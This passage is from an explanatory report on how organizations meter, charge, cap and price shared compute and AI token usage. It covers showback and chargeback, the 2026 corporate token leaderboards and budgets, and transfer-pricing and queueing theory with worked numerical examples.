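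Other recent work recommends the walltime itself, so a bad prediction can again get a job killed. *SafeWall* (2026) adds a safety margin to each prediction, set separately for each user. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) tested a similar idea on about 24 million jobs from Japan's Fugaku supercomputer and 11 million from Eagle, a machine at a US energy laboratory. This approach reduced the gap between requested and actual times by roughly 20–26%, while fewer than 1% of jobs were terminated. Much of the padding remained because killing so few jobs requires leaving most of them extra time.

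These logs cover supercomputer jobs in general, and machine-learning jobs may be easier to predict in one respect. A training run often has a fixed number of similar steps, so timing the first few hundred gives a good forecast of the whole run. However, users can't make this forecast until the run has started, and it is unreliable if a researcher plans to abandon the run should the results look poor, because the run's length then depends on results that aren't yet known.

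### Checking, predicting or charging

A centre that still asks users for walltimes can check them afterwards. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend comparing what users requested with what they consumed and letting the record affect their later priority, with graduated penalties, a right of appeal and a grace period for newcomers. Some British facilities already do something similar. DiRAC, which serves physicists and astronomers, reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. Its unused credits also expire every quarter.

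The case for such penalties rests more on reasoning than on measured results. Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed seven organizations, but their survey had only ten respondents, mostly people who run or support the systems rather than use them. They used American job logs because they could not obtain any from British facilities, and they did not simulate their model of strategic users. In one experiment, they shortened the running times of 20% of jobs, which reduced the average wait from 222 to 195 minutes and changed the waits of the other jobs too. This shows that one user's running time affects other users' waits, but it doesn't show the effect of padding, because the experiment did not change users' estimates.

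Penalties for unused time could also backfire. When a job with a padded estimate ends early, other jobs can use its machines, so the padding mostly harms the schedule. If users lose priority for finishing early, some will waste machine time by keeping their jobs running until the walltime is up, much as the search company's users wrote loops to keep their dedicated machines busy. The penalty would also fall on people who are merely unsure how long their jobs will take, and the experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that many of them couldn't estimate much better.

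Prediction has the strongest evidence and requires nothing new from users, but it doesn't give the scheduler information about which jobs matter. In another simulation by Zachariadis and colleagues, a planner with full information about 500 jobs completed all of them by their deadlines. Ordinary scheduling rules delivered only about two thirds of the jobs' total value, even though jobs waited about half as long on average.

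Charging for reserved time makes users weigh the safety of requesting extra time against its cost. A well-designed contract can even lead them to report a chosen quantile of their running time, such as the time they will exceed only once in ten runs. But the right charge depends on how busy the cluster is. When Zachariadis and colleagues replayed a real log from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University, only about 25% of its capacity was in use, and average waits were between two and five minutes under every rule they tried. Padded walltimes there would have delayed hardly anyone, and a charge high enough to discourage them would mainly have led users to risk having their jobs killed.

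## Does showing or charging units the cost of compute change what they use?

A unit that never sees what its chips cost has little reason to hand any back. A centre can report to a unit what its usage costs without billing it (*showback*), or bill the unit's own budget (*chargeback*). Both rely on the same calculations, but under chargeback the unit also loses money it could have spent on something else.

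People seem to change how much compute they use when their employer displays their usage, although at several large companies in 2026 they used more. There is less evidence on the effect of charging.

### From meter to bill

The centre first has to meter usage. The scheduler logs how many chips each job used, for how long, and which unit ran it. This is simple if every job carries a unit's name, but people also launch jobs from shared accounts, and some services work for several units. If the sales and legal departments use the same AI model, the centre has to log which department sent each question before it can divide the cost. The log can also understate what a job takes up. A job that uses one chip in an eight-chip machine but fills the machine's memory is logged as one chip, though nobody else can use the other seven.

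The centre then has to decide who pays for capacity that no job used. Suppose its 100 chips cost $144,000 a month whether or not anyone uses them. Over 30 days they supply 72,000 chip-hours (one chip for one hour), so each chip-hour costs $2. Unit A reserves 40,000 chip-hours, B 20,000 and C 12,000. C uses everything it reserved, but A uses only 30,000 and B 18,000. The 12,000 idle chip-hours cost $24,000, and the centre has at least three ways to assign that cost.

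| Method | A pays | B pays | C pays | Centre pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread idle cost over usage ($2.40 per hour used) | $72,000 | $43,200 | $28,800 | $0 |
| Centre absorbs idle cost ($2 per hour used) | $60,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Charge for reservations ($2 per hour reserved) | $80,000 | $40,000 | $24,000 | $0 |

Only the last method charges A in full for the capacity it reserves but doesn't use. Under the first, C pays $4,800 towards chips that A and B reserved and left idle. Under the second, A's 10,000 idle hours cost it nothing, so the bill gives it no reason to reserve less. A centre that wants to discourage inflated requests has to charge units for what they reserve, but many meters record only usage.

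Some shared costs don't clearly belong to any one unit. Suppose the network, storage and support staff cost another $18,000. If the centre splits this in proportion to chip-hours used, A pays $9,000, B $5,400 and C $3,600. If it splits the cost equally, each pays $6,000. If C's few jobs move enormous amounts of data, neither split is close to what C costs the centre.

Once the centre has settled on a method, it sets a rate, either in advance from a forecast or at the end of the month from actual costs. It multiplies each unit's hours by the rate and sends the unit a statement. Showback ends there. Under chargeback, the finance department also deducts the amount from the unit's budget. It matters whose budget is charged, because if the bill goes to a department of 200 people, the researcher who starts a job may never hear about it.

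### What happens when one unit cuts its use

The first method in the table sets the rate at average cost, the total cost divided by the hours used. It recovers exactly what the centre spends, so finance departments have reason to like it. But most of the cost of a cluster is fixed, so when one unit uses less, the rate rises for the others.

Suppose A drops some experiments and halves its use, from 30,000 chip-hours to 15,000. The centre now divides the same $144,000 by 45,000 hours, and the rate rises from $2.40 to $3.20. A's bill falls by $24,000, while B's rises by $14,400 and C's by $9,600, a total of $24,000. The organization has saved nothing except some electricity. A's cut would help only if another unit wanted the chips, or if the centre bought fewer next time.

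If units may also rent chips outside, at $3 an hour, the rate can keep rising.

| Units on the cluster | Hours used | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, as before | 60,000 | $2.40 |
| A halves its use | 45,000 | $3.20 |
| C moves to an outside supplier | 33,000 | $4.36 |
| A moves too | 18,000 | $8.00 |

C saves $2,400 a month by leaving, because it pays $36,000 outside instead of $38,400 inside. The organization pays that $36,000 on top of the cost of its own cluster, which had room for C's work. Each unit that leaves has read its bill correctly and saves itself money, but after A has left too, the organization spends $225,000 a month, compared with $144,000 if both had stayed. Accountants call this a death spiral.

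The same formula gives units the wrong signal in busy months. If they use all 72,000 hours, the rate falls to $2, its lowest, just when chips are scarcest. Fixing the rate a year in advance stops the spiral, but the centre must then cover any shortfall. At $2.40 an hour and 45,000 hours of use, it recovers $108,000 and is left $36,000 short. The next section discusses what the rate should be instead.

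This problem is smaller for organizations that pay for AI services by usage. Suppliers usually charge by the *token*, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. If an employee sends fewer prompts, the supplier's bill is lower, so charging the employee's unit the supplier's price passes on a cost that the company can avoid. In 2026 many companies discovered how large that cost had become.

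### The leaderboards of 2026

Early in the year, several technology companies were urging staff to use AI as much as they could. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026) summarizes research by SemiAnalysis, which found that Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The $221 million in the headline works out to about $3.70 per million tokens, but the article doesn't explain how the total was calculated. One employee built a dashboard called "Claudeconomics" that ranked the 250 heaviest users. People competed for titles such as "Token Legend", and some reportedly left AI agents running for hours just to consume tokens. The dashboard came down two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it.

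Amazon withdrew its own leaderboard after employees began gaming it, Financial Express reported. After the consulting company Accenture began monitoring AI use, staff used more tokens to show how keenly they had adopted AI, according to ITPro's *What we're seeing right now is just rapid escalation*.

A leaderboard differs from showback because it displays usage without the cost and treats a high figure as an achievement. But it uses the same metering, and people plainly paid attention to it. Landymore (2026) noted in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Meta also counted AI use in performance reviews, so some employees may have been thinking of their reviews rather than their rank. Nobody has separated the two effects. If a centre introduces showback, staff will probably interpret their usage figures according to what their managers reward, so a monthly statement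 of costs won't do much in a company that still promotes its heaviest users.

### Caps

High bills then led some companies to limit AI use. Uber reportedly spent its annual AI budget in four months after telling employees to use AI as much as possible. In response, it capped spending on agentic coding tools, which write and test software over many steps with little supervision, at $1,500 per employee per month. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* lists Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code among the tools Uber limited. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that AT&T, Meta and Walmart were also restricting use by June.

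Other companies tried persuasion first. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* describes leaked messages in which Atlassian, Adobe, Amazon and others plead with staff to use less powerful models. At one company, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month.

SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 business customers and found that most now had AI budgets. Some capped employees at $250 or $500 a month, while Workday and Stripe allowed around $2,000. These customers were not a random sample, so the findings don't show how common such limits are. Landymore cites an index showing that the heaviest-spending businesses spend about $7,500 per employee per month on AI. The index comes from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. IBTimes UK reports that the median company spends far less. Gartner, a research firm that sells advice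 on technology spending, forecasts that 80% of large organizations will significantly overrun their budgets for usage-priced coding tools by 2027.

A cap is a quota measured in dollars. Unlike a charge, it gives an Uber employee who uses $300 of tokens a month no new reason to economize, since the next $1,200 is still free to them. An employee whose work justifies $4,000 has to stop at $1,500. Suppose a team has one such person and nine who need $500 each. The team needs $8,500 in total, well below the $15,000 that ten individual caps allow, but its heaviest user still has to stop at $1,500.

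A team budget avoids this. Palo Alto Networks, a security company where more than 6,000 engineers use AI coding tools daily, sets budgets by team because individual quotas risk stifling innovation, one of its vice-presidents told Financial Express. With a shared budget of $8,500, the team could cover everyone's needs, and anything one member wasted would leave less for the others. That may restrain people more than a statement from the finance department would in a team of ten who know each other's work, but probably not in a team of 300.

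### Accenture's charge

Accenture came closest to chargeback. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal announcement that, from 1 October, the company would centrally fund only $29 a month per person for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Employees who need more must find a project or team to pay for it. Some employees had been using $500 to $1,000 worth a month.

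Several headlines called this a limit, but Mint's *Accenture sets ₹2,700 per employee monthly limit on Claude AI usage* reports that Accenture hasn't prohibited use beyond $29. TechRadar's *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude* (2026) calls it a soft limit. Accenture's spokesperson told Cox that the company makes AI available to all its people and provides "the right tool for the right work", a reply that neither confirms nor denies the figure.

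A project pays nothing for the first $29 of a person's monthly usage and the full amount above that, so someone who uses $600 a month now adds $571 to its costs. Employees reacted immediately, but the messages Cox saw are mostly about who pays. Some employees tried to move from the General plan to the Premium plan, which includes $250 of usage a week (about $1,083 a month), so that their projects would not be charged. That allowance would cover even the heaviest users he describes. Upgrading the $600 user would save the project $571, but it would save Accenture nothing and might cost it more, since a Premium account costs more to begin with.

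One employee was using Claude Code heavily to build a tool for several of Accenture's clients. This is the problem of shared costs again, because it isn't obvious which project should pay. If one client's project pays for it all, its manager has a reason to stop work that benefits the others and is worth more than its tokens cost.

The charge may also miss some of the use that worried Accenture. In leaked audio obtained by 404 Media, the company discussed how to stop non-technical workers from using tokens on trivial tasks such as turning PDFs into slides. Someone who does this a few times a month could stay under $29 and never be charged, while engineers with large bills would be charged for almost everything they do.

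In July, Accenture (2026) launched a consulting service that links clients' token use to teams, workflows and business outcomes, which is a form of showback. The announcement is marketing and isn't evidence that the approach reduces spending.

It is too early to say how the $29 rule affected total use, and comparing September with October wouldn't settle it. Accenture also reviews licences periodically, and at least one employee lost access altogether, so use could fall for reasons unrelated to the charge. It is also hard to isolate the effect of charges or cost reports at the other companies, which often changed their limits, default models and messages to staff within a few months. A company could learn much more by randomly assigning teams to receive cost statements, pay charges or get neither, but none of the companies in these reports appears to have tried this.

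### When a statement is enough

Without such a trial, the choice between showback and chargeback depends mostly on what kind of waste the centre has. Some waste benefits nobody, such as when a researcher forgets to shut down eight chips after a project ends, or a script calls an expensive model when a cheap one would do. The unit loses nothing by fixing these, so a statement that points them out may be enough. Showback is cheap, avoids disputes over money and lets the centre correct its meters before any budget depends on them. However, it works only if somebody reads the statement, which a busy manager may not do.

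A statement does much less to reduce waste that benefits the unit. In the earlier example, A holds 10,000 spare chip-hours because it fears a shortage. If a statement shows A that they cost the organization $20,000, A may reasonably keep them, since somebody else is paying. If the $20,000 comes out of A's own budget, A has to choose between the spare chips and, say, another engineer for a month. Some units will still pay for spare capacity. Teams at Google pay for Borg quota, and many still overbuy it.

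Chargeback also causes losses. If A has an experiment worth $1.50 per chip-hour and the rate is $2.40, A won't run it, even if the chips are idle and running them costs only $0.30 an hour each in electricity. Over 10,000 chip-hours, the organization forgoes $12,000. Rates also lead to disputes. In the first table, A pays $8,000 less under the first method than under the third, so it has good reason to argue for the first method every month.

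Employees can also move their work to tools the centre doesn't charge for. SemiAnalysis found people drafting in Microsoft 365 Copilot because it didn't count against their token budgets, and using Claude or OpenAI's Codex only for harder tasks. This may be what the company wants if it pays a flat fee for Copilot, since the extra drafts then cost it nothing, but under usage-based pricing the cost only moves to a different invoice. Some suppliers, including GitHub, have switched from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, so companies may now need to charge units for tools they sensibly left uncharged last year.

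A charge reveals little about which work matters most. If unit A pays $2.40 for a chip-hour, the centre learns that A values it at $2.40 or more, but not whether it is worth $3 or $30. If units want 130 chips at that rate and there are only 100, they are all willing to pay, so the centre still has to choose between them. Showback reveals even less, because the unit gives up nothing. A charge also changes what units use only if their budgets are firm. Uber's AI budget was supposed to last a year but ran out in four months, and employees could keep spending because the company found more money.

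## What should an internal price for compute be?

A price based only on the centre's costs can be too low, so that units want more chips than there are, or too high, so that chips sit idle while units turn down worthwhile work. The right price also depends on how much the units want the chips.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the general rule in 1956, and *The Economics of Transfer Pricing* (Eden, 2018) summarizes it. Suppose one division of a firm makes a part and another builds it into a product for sale. If the part has no outside market, the buying division should pay the part's marginal cost, the cost of making one more. The buying division will then order another part only if it earns the firm at least what it costs to make. If the part trades in a competitive outside market, the buying division should pay the market price, because the firm could have sold the part there.

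Marginal cost has to include whatever the organization gives up. On a cluster with idle chips, that is little more than electricity, so at 30 cents a chip-hour the experiment worth $1.50 goes ahead. On a full cluster, giving unit A another chip takes one from unit B, so the marginal cost is the value of the work B would have done with it.

### The value of one more chip

Suppose the centre has 100 chips for the month and electricity costs almost nothing. Each additional chip is worth slightly less to a unit than the one before. A's *q*th chip is worth 10 − 0.1*q* credits, and B's is worth 8 − 0.05*q*. Each unit buys chips until the next one is worth less than the price *p*, so A buys 100 − 10*p* and B buys 160 − 20*p*. Their total demand is 260 − 30*p*, which equals the supply of 100 when *p* is 5.33.

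At this *clearing price*, where demand equals supply, A takes 46.7 chips and B takes 53.3. The last chip is worth 5.33 credits to each of them, so moving chips from one to the other would reduce the total value. One more chip would add about 5.33 credits of value, which the centre can compare with the cost of buying or renting one.

A full-cost rate equals this price only by chance. At a rate of 4 credits, the units want 140 chips and the centre has to ration them again. At 7, they take only 50 and the other 50 sit idle, which reduces the total value of the units' work from 713 credits to 405. *Flexible Pricing of Computer Services* (1968) describes both problems in university computing centres that charged average cost, and proposes charges that vary with demand and with the speed of service each user chooses.

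The clearing price doesn't always produce much more value than a crude rule. In this example, giving each unit 50 chips would produce 712.5 credits of value, less than one credit below the best result. Finding the clearing price is more worthwhile when units' needs differ widely or change from month to month in ways the centre can't see.

### When outsiders will pay for the chips

Suppose outside customers will now pay 6 credits a chip for as many chips as the centre offers. The internal price should rise to 6. A and B then take 40 chips each, and the centre sells the remaining 20. Google rents out its chips through Google Cloud, so it has to compare the value of using a chip internally with what outside customers would pay for it, whether or not it uses an internal price to do so.

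Both units will object because, after paying for their chips, they are together 60 credits worse off than at a price of 5.33. But the centre collects about 67 credits more from the units and outsiders combined, so the organization gains nearly 7. The gain comes from selling outsiders 20 chips whose internal uses were worth less than 6 credits each.

An organization usually pays more to rent a chip than it would receive for renting one out. Eden credits J.R. Gould (1964) with the rule for this case. If outsiders charge 7 credits for a chip but pay only 4, the organization should neither rent chips from them nor rent any out, and the internal price should stay at 5.33. If rising demand pushed the internal price above 7, the centre should rent chips from outside and charge the units 7. If falling demand pushed it below 4, the centre should rent chips out and charge the units 4.

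The market-price rule also assumes that one unit's decisions don't affect another's costs or sales. This assumption can fail if the outside customer is a rival. If a company rents chips to another AI laboratory for 6 credits each and loses customers to the model trained on them, the company gains less than 6 credits per chip. The rule is also unreliable where the outside market is thin, because a quoted price may not hold for the hundreds of chips the company wants to sell.

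### Finding the price by adjustment

The centre can find the clearing price without knowing what chips are worth to each unit. It announces a price, asks each unit how many chips it wants at that price, and adjusts. Suppose it starts at 4 credits and raises the price by 0.05 for every chip of excess demand, or lowers it by 0.05 for every chip left over.

| Announced price | A wants | B wants | Total | Next change |
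|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 60 | 80 | 140 | +2.00 |
| 6.00 | 40 | 40 | 80 | −1.00 |
| 5.00 | 50 | 60 | 110 | +0.50 |
| 5.50 | 45 | 50 | 95 | −0.25 |
| 5.25 | 47.5 | 55 | 102.5 | +0.125 |

The price swings above and below 5.33 by less each time. If the centre changed the price by more than about 0.067 per chip, the swings would grow instead. The centre should also wait until the price settles before handing out chips. Otherwise, units may start projects at 4 credits that they would abandon at 6.

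A has no reason to inflate its request in this process, because it has to pay for what it gets. But A is large enough to move the price, which gives it a reason to ask for too little. Suppose it requests 17.5 fewer chips at every price than it wants. The price then settles at 4.75, with 35 chips for A and 65 for B. A loses nearly 12 chips that were worth more to it than the price, but it pays less for the other 35, and its net benefit rises from 109 credits to 122.5. The organization loses about 10 credits of value because the chips A gave up go to less valuable work at B.

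This temptation shrinks quickly as the number of units grows. With ten units like A, ten like B and 1,000 chips, one A-type unit does best by holding back only about 1.5 chips, which gains it about 0.1 credits. Prices therefore work better among many small teams than between two big divisions.

Hirshleifer recognized the problem and stipulated that the buying division must not exploit its influence on the price. Enzer (1975), in *The Static Theory of Transfer Pricing*, objected that enforcing this practically means telling the division how much to buy, which defeats the purpose of a price. He proposed charging a form of average cost instead. If a single buyer's total bill always equals the total cost of supplying it, one more chip adds its marginal cost to the bill, and the buyer can't make its other chips cheaper by buying fewer.

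Enzer presented this as a refutation of Hirshleifer, but the buyer still compares the value of one more chip with its marginal cost. The scheme also depends on the buyer knowing how its bill will change with the amount it takes, whereas a unit charged a flat $2.40 an hour needs to know only that rate. When several units share a full cluster, each unit's bill would have to reflect what the others lose, which is the idea behind economists' truth-inducing payments.

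Bonin (1978) reported in *On the manipulation of transfer prices in a static environment* that economists commonly accepted marginal cost as the correct transfer price, although firms more often used some form of average cost.

### When the cost is delay

On many clusters, one unit's job doesn't exclude another's but makes it wait. Free access then seems to regulate itself, since a long queue discourages people from submitting more jobs. Mendelson (1985), in *Pricing Computer Services*, showed why this isn't enough. A user weighs the value of a job against her own wait and ignores the extra waiting it causes everyone else. The price should equal the cost of that extra waiting:

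*p* = *v* × *λ* × d*W*/d*λ*

Here *v* is the cost of delaying a job by an hour, *λ* is the number of jobs that arrive per hour, and *W* is the average time from a job's arrival to its completion. The last factor is the rate at which *W* increases with *λ*.

Suppose a cluster can finish ten jobs an hour on average, and each hour of delay costs 1 credit per job. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and running times, a job spends an average of *W* = 1/(10 − *λ*) hours in the system when *λ* jobs arrive per hour. Suppose also that the most valuable jobs are admitted first, and that an additional job is worth 14.5 − 1.5*λ* credits.

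| | Free access | Price of 2 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per hour | 9 | 8 |
| Average time to completion | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Value of jobs, per hour | 69.75 | 68 |
| Cost of delay, per hour | 9 | 4 |
| Value minus delay | 60.75 | 64 |

With free access, users add jobs until the next one is worth only 1 credit, the cost of its own hour of waiting. At eight jobs an hour, another job adds two hours to the others' combined waiting time, so the price is 2 credits. Dropping the least valuable ninth of the jobs halves the average time to completion.

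Mendelson found a hint of this effect in a comparison of Dartmouth College, which offered free access in the 1970s, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dartmouth's machine did about 30% more processing, but he estimated that its average delay was about 2.5 times as long. He took the figures from an article that favoured free access, and his estimate depends on the two systems being otherwise similar.

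The right price usually leaves the centre with a deficit. Suppose capacity to finish one job an hour costs 2 credits an hour, which makes ten jobs an hour the best size for this cluster. The centre spends 20 credits an hour and collects 16. Mendelson proved that this deficit equals the cost of the users' delay whenever the cost of capacity is proportional to its size. The users' waiting in effect covers part of the system's cost, but the centre can't count it as revenue.

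To break even, the centre would have to charge about 2.62 credits, and users would submit 7.6 jobs an hour instead of 8. This would reduce net value by only about 0.2 of the 64 credits, so breaking even does little harm in this case. It did much more harm in the death spiral, where users could leave for an outside supplier.

The price of 2 credits also happens to equal the cost of one more unit of capacity. *Pricing Computer Services Under Alternative Control Structures* finds that charging this marginal capacity cost is often optimal if users have no private information. This rule is convenient because a centre usually knows the cost of hardware better than the value of its users' time, but users usually do have private information.

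Mendelson suggests trial and error when the value of jobs is unknown. The centre sets a price, waits for usage to settle and measures the delay. Users add jobs until the last one is worth only the price plus its own wait, so the centre can estimate that job's value. In the example, if access were free, the centre would find that the last job is worth 1 credit but causes 10 credits of delay, including its own, so it should raise the price.

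The same reasoning shows that spare capacity is not necessarily wasted. In one of Mendelson's examples, the best average utilization is 75% for a system that runs routine batch work and about 38% for one whose users are waiting at their terminals. Selling half of the second system to raise its utilization would make those users wait much longer.

### Priority classes

The centre can put urgent jobs first by charging each priority class for the delay its jobs cause. A single price for all jobs wouldn't do this, and if priority labels were free, every user would claim urgency.

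Suppose that five of the eight jobs arriving each hour are urgent and lose 5 credits for every hour of delay, while the other three are patient and lose 1. Urgent jobs interrupt patient ones. The same queueing model gives these figures:

| Class | Average time | Delay one more job causes urgent jobs | Delay it causes patient jobs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 12 minutes | 0.2 hours | 2.1 hours | 3.1 credits |
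| Patient | 60 minutes | none | 1.5 hours | 1.5 credits |

The price of an urgent job is 0.2 × 5 + 2.1 × 1 = 3.1 credits. Choosing the urgent class costs 1.6 credits more and saves 48 minutes. The owner of an urgent job values those 48 minutes at 4 credits and pays the difference, while the owner of a non-urgent job values them at 0.8 credits and accepts the longer wait. The centre doesn't have to judge whose work is urgent, and the total cost of delay falls from 14 credits an hour to 8.

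If the urgent class cost only 0.5 credits more, the owners of jobs that can wait would choose it too, and if it cost 5 credits more, nobody would. To set the price difference, the centre needs to estimate roughly how many jobs of each kind will arrive and how much their owners lose from delay, but it doesn't need to know which particular jobs are urgent.

The centre also has to know how long jobs run, because a longer job delays the others more. *Price and Service Discrimination in Queuing Systems* shows that users choose the right class if their jobs take similar amounts of time and each user is tiny compared with the whole system. When a large unit submits a job, much of the delay falls on its own other jobs. The unit already bears that delay, so charging it the full price would count the delay twice and lead it to submit too few jobs.

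### When compute saves managers effort

So far each unit has wanted chips for the value of the work it can do with them. Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982), in *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, considered managers who also want resources because having more makes their jobs easier. A team with more chips might skip weeks of work making its code efficient and still get the same results. In their model, headquarters can observe neither how productive the resource is in a division nor how hard its manager works, so it can't tell whether a good result came from an easy project or a hard-working manager.

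When the resource isn't scarce, their solution is for headquarters to announce a schedule of transfer prices and let each manager choose one. The chosen price determines how much of the resource the division receives, and headquarters deducts the resource's cost from a fixed payment to the manager.

A made-up example shows how this can lead two units, A and B, to choose different packages. Suppose chips cost the organization 2 credits each. A's manager values the effort she would save at 100 credits with 20 chips and 160 with 40. B's manager values the effort he would save at 60 and 80 credits. The centre offers 20 chips at 2.75 credits each or 40 at 2.50. A's manager would gain 45 credits from the smaller package and 60 from the larger, so she takes 40 chips. B's manager would gain 5 credits from the smaller package and lose 20 on the larger, so he takes 20 chips.

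A flat price of 2 credits would have led to the same choices but left the managers with 80 and 20 credits of benefit instead of 60 and 5. The schedule lets the organization keep more of the gain, which matters if it has to reward managers for effort it can't see.

When an organization is short of chips, the limit on capacity makes the best scheme more complicated, but Harris, Kriebel and Raviv found that it still resembles the simpler one. The scheme also charges managers personally, whereas most companies charge a department's budget, which a manager may not mind spending to save herself work.

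### A supplier with its own interests

We have assumed that somebody calculates all these prices for the good of the whole organization. Headquarters often can't do this because it doesn't know the marginal cost of each internal service, as *Internal Pricing* (Baldenius, 2008) points out. It may then ask the supplying division for a cost figure, which the division has reason to inflate if it gains from a higher price. At an inflated price, the buyer purchases too little. If the buyer also has market power over its own customers, it adds a second markup to the first.

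Headquarters could instead let the two sides negotiate. A unit that can take its work elsewhere may then get a better price than one that can't, even if its work is worth less. Negotiation can also create what economists call the *holdup problem*. Suppose a team spends six months adapting its code to the company's own chips, which makes it reluctant to switch. The division that runs the chips can now demand more for them. A team that expects this may not adapt its code, even if that would save the company money.

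Despite this drawback, *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* finds that bargaining often works better than letting the supplier state its own costs, because the supplier inflates the price and this reduces the quantity too much. The paper compares the two methods for one buyer and one seller who know each other's costs and values. A centre that serves 300 projects would have to bargain with many units, and the time this takes could easily outweigh the benefit of better prices.

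Some companies go further and run the computing department as a profit centre, judging it by the profit it makes from other departments. This gives it a reason to control its costs, but also to keep chips scarce. In the two-unit example, suppose the department can buy any number of chips at 4 credits each. The organization gains from every chip worth more than that, so the department should buy 140 and charge 4. But the department makes the most profit, 163 credits, by buying only 70 and charging 6.33, which leaves the organization 82 credits worse off than with 140 chips.

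Delay makes the problem worse. Mendelson shows that a profit centre may reduce both its capacity and the share of it in use, because users will pay more when the queue is short. In one of his examples, the profit centre would build only a quarter of the capacity that would be best for the organization, even if utilization were the same in both cases. The service would look excellent if judged only by waiting times, which don't count the jobs driven away by the high price.

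## When is a quota better than a price?

A centre often has to set its rates or quotas for the quarter before it knows what units will need, since an experiment may go unexpectedly well or a deadline may move. A price may then leave units wanting far more chips than the centre can supply, while a quota may hold back a unit whose work has become urgent. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which of these mistakes does an organization more harm.

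The units in his paper produce something, such as clean air or ball bearings, but he noted that the same reasoning applies to dividing a scarce good, such as gasoline, among its users. If the centre knew everything, the choice between a quota and a price wouldn't matter, because for each quota it could set a price that led the unit to choose the same amount.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose one unit draws on a supply of compute measured in blocks of 100 chips. When the unit has *q* blocks, one more is worth *a* + *u* − *bq* to it. The centre knows *a*, the usual value of the first block, and *b*, the rate at which the value falls with each further block. It doesn't know *u*, which is positive when the unit needs more compute than usual and negative when it needs less. On average *u* is zero, and its variance is *s*². The marginal cost of supply is *m* + *cq*, which includes the value of any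 other work the chips would have done.

The centre sets the quota at the amount *Q* where the expected value of another block equals its cost. This means *a* − *bQ* = *m* + *cQ*, so *Q* = (*a* − *m*)/(*b* + *c*).

To set a price, the organization charges *P* = *a* − *bQ*, at which a unit with its usual needs would buy *Q*. But the unit knows *u* and buys until another block is worth only *P* to it, so it takes *Q* + *u*/*b*.

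The price thus changes the amount by *u*/*b* compared with the quota. At *Q*, another block is worth *u* more than it costs. This surplus shrinks by *b* + *c* with each block, because the value falls while the cost rises. The net gain from the change is

*u* × (*u*/*b*) − ½(*b* + *c*)(*u*/*b*)² = *u*²(*b* − *c*)/(2*b*²)

The formula also holds when *u* is negative and the unit takes less. Since *u*² averages *s*², the expected advantage of a price over a quota is

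*s*²(*b* − *c*)/(2*b*²)

The quota is better than the price if *c* is larger than *b*, and worse if *c* is smaller. The unit can't adjust its use to its needs under a quota, but it adjusts too much under a price, because the price stays the same while the cost of supplying the unit rises. These two errors are the same size when *b* equals *c*.

### Cloud capacity and an owned cluster

Let *a* = 20 and *b* = 2, and let *u* be +2 or −2 with equal probability, so that *s*² = 4. The centre either rents cloud capacity at a marginal cost of 15 + 0.5*q* credits or uses its own nearly full cluster at 4 + 6*q*. In both cases the best quota is 2 blocks and the best price is 16 credits a block. At that price, the unit takes 3 blocks when its needs are high and 1 when they are low.

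| | Cloud (*c* = 0.5) | Own cluster (*c* = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount when needs are high | 2.8 blocks | 2.25 blocks |
| Best amount when needs are low | 1.2 blocks | 1.75 blocks |
| Average loss under the price | 0.05 credits | 2.25 credits |
| Average loss under the quota | 0.80 credits | 0.25 credits |
| Advantage of the price | +0.75 credits | −2 credits |

The unit behaves the same way in both cases. By the end of the third block, the marginal cost on the cloud is 16.5 credits, so a price of 16 is nearly right. On the cluster the marginal cost is 22, but the unit still pays 16.

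The slope *c* depends on how easily the organization can get more compute. If it could buy and sell any amount outside at a fixed price, *c* would be zero and an internal price would always be better than a quota. Costs usually rise less steeply over a longer period, because the organization has time to find substitutes or order hardware. Quotas may therefore suit this month's cluster better than next year's purchases.

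Losses from a shortage rise very steeply when work depends on several things arriving together. Weitzman's example is a shortage of specialized ball bearings, which idles all the machines and materials waiting for them. A training run that can't start until its last few chips are available has the same problem.

Weitzman concluded that a price can go badly wrong more easily than a quota. With the numbers above, the price can beat the quota by at most 1 credit, however flat the cost, but there is no limit to how much worse it can do. Its disadvantage grows when the unit reacts strongly to prices. If *b* were 1, with *a* set so that the best quota is still 2 blocks, the unit would take anything from 0 to 4 blocks at a price of 16. On the owned cluster, the price would then do 10 credits worse than the quota.

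He also thought it telling that private companies almost never allocated resources by transfer prices alone. Ford and General Motors had tried limited versions of this about a decade earlier and gone back to planning. He conceded that companies might have other reasons, such as divisions whose decisions affect one another.

### Many units

When more units share a cluster, unusually high needs in some tend to offset unusually low needs in others, so total use varies less in proportion to the cluster. Suppose ten units like this one share a cluster ten times as large, so that the marginal cost rises by 0.6 credits per block instead of 6. If their needs are independent, a price of 16 produces 0.7 credits more per unit than ten fixed quotas. The price also lets units with urgent work take more while others take less.

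This advantage disappears if the units' needs rise and fall together. Weitzman's formula for *n* similar units accounts for this by replacing the slope *c* with *c* × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*], where *ρ* is the correlation between their needs. With ten units and a correlation of 0.5, the price does 0.65 credits worse per unit than quotas. The two rules perform equally well at a correlation of about 0.26. A conference deadline or a rival's new model could easily push the correlation above that.

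A surge may also raise the cost of supply. Suppose the supplier in the cloud example charges 1 credit more per block when the unit's needs are high and 1 credit less when they are low. The price's advantage then falls from 0.75 credits to −0.25, because the unit takes more compute when it is most expensive. If the supplier's charges vary for reasons unrelated to the unit's needs, they hurt both rules equally, so the price's advantage doesn't change.

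### Fixing the total but not the split

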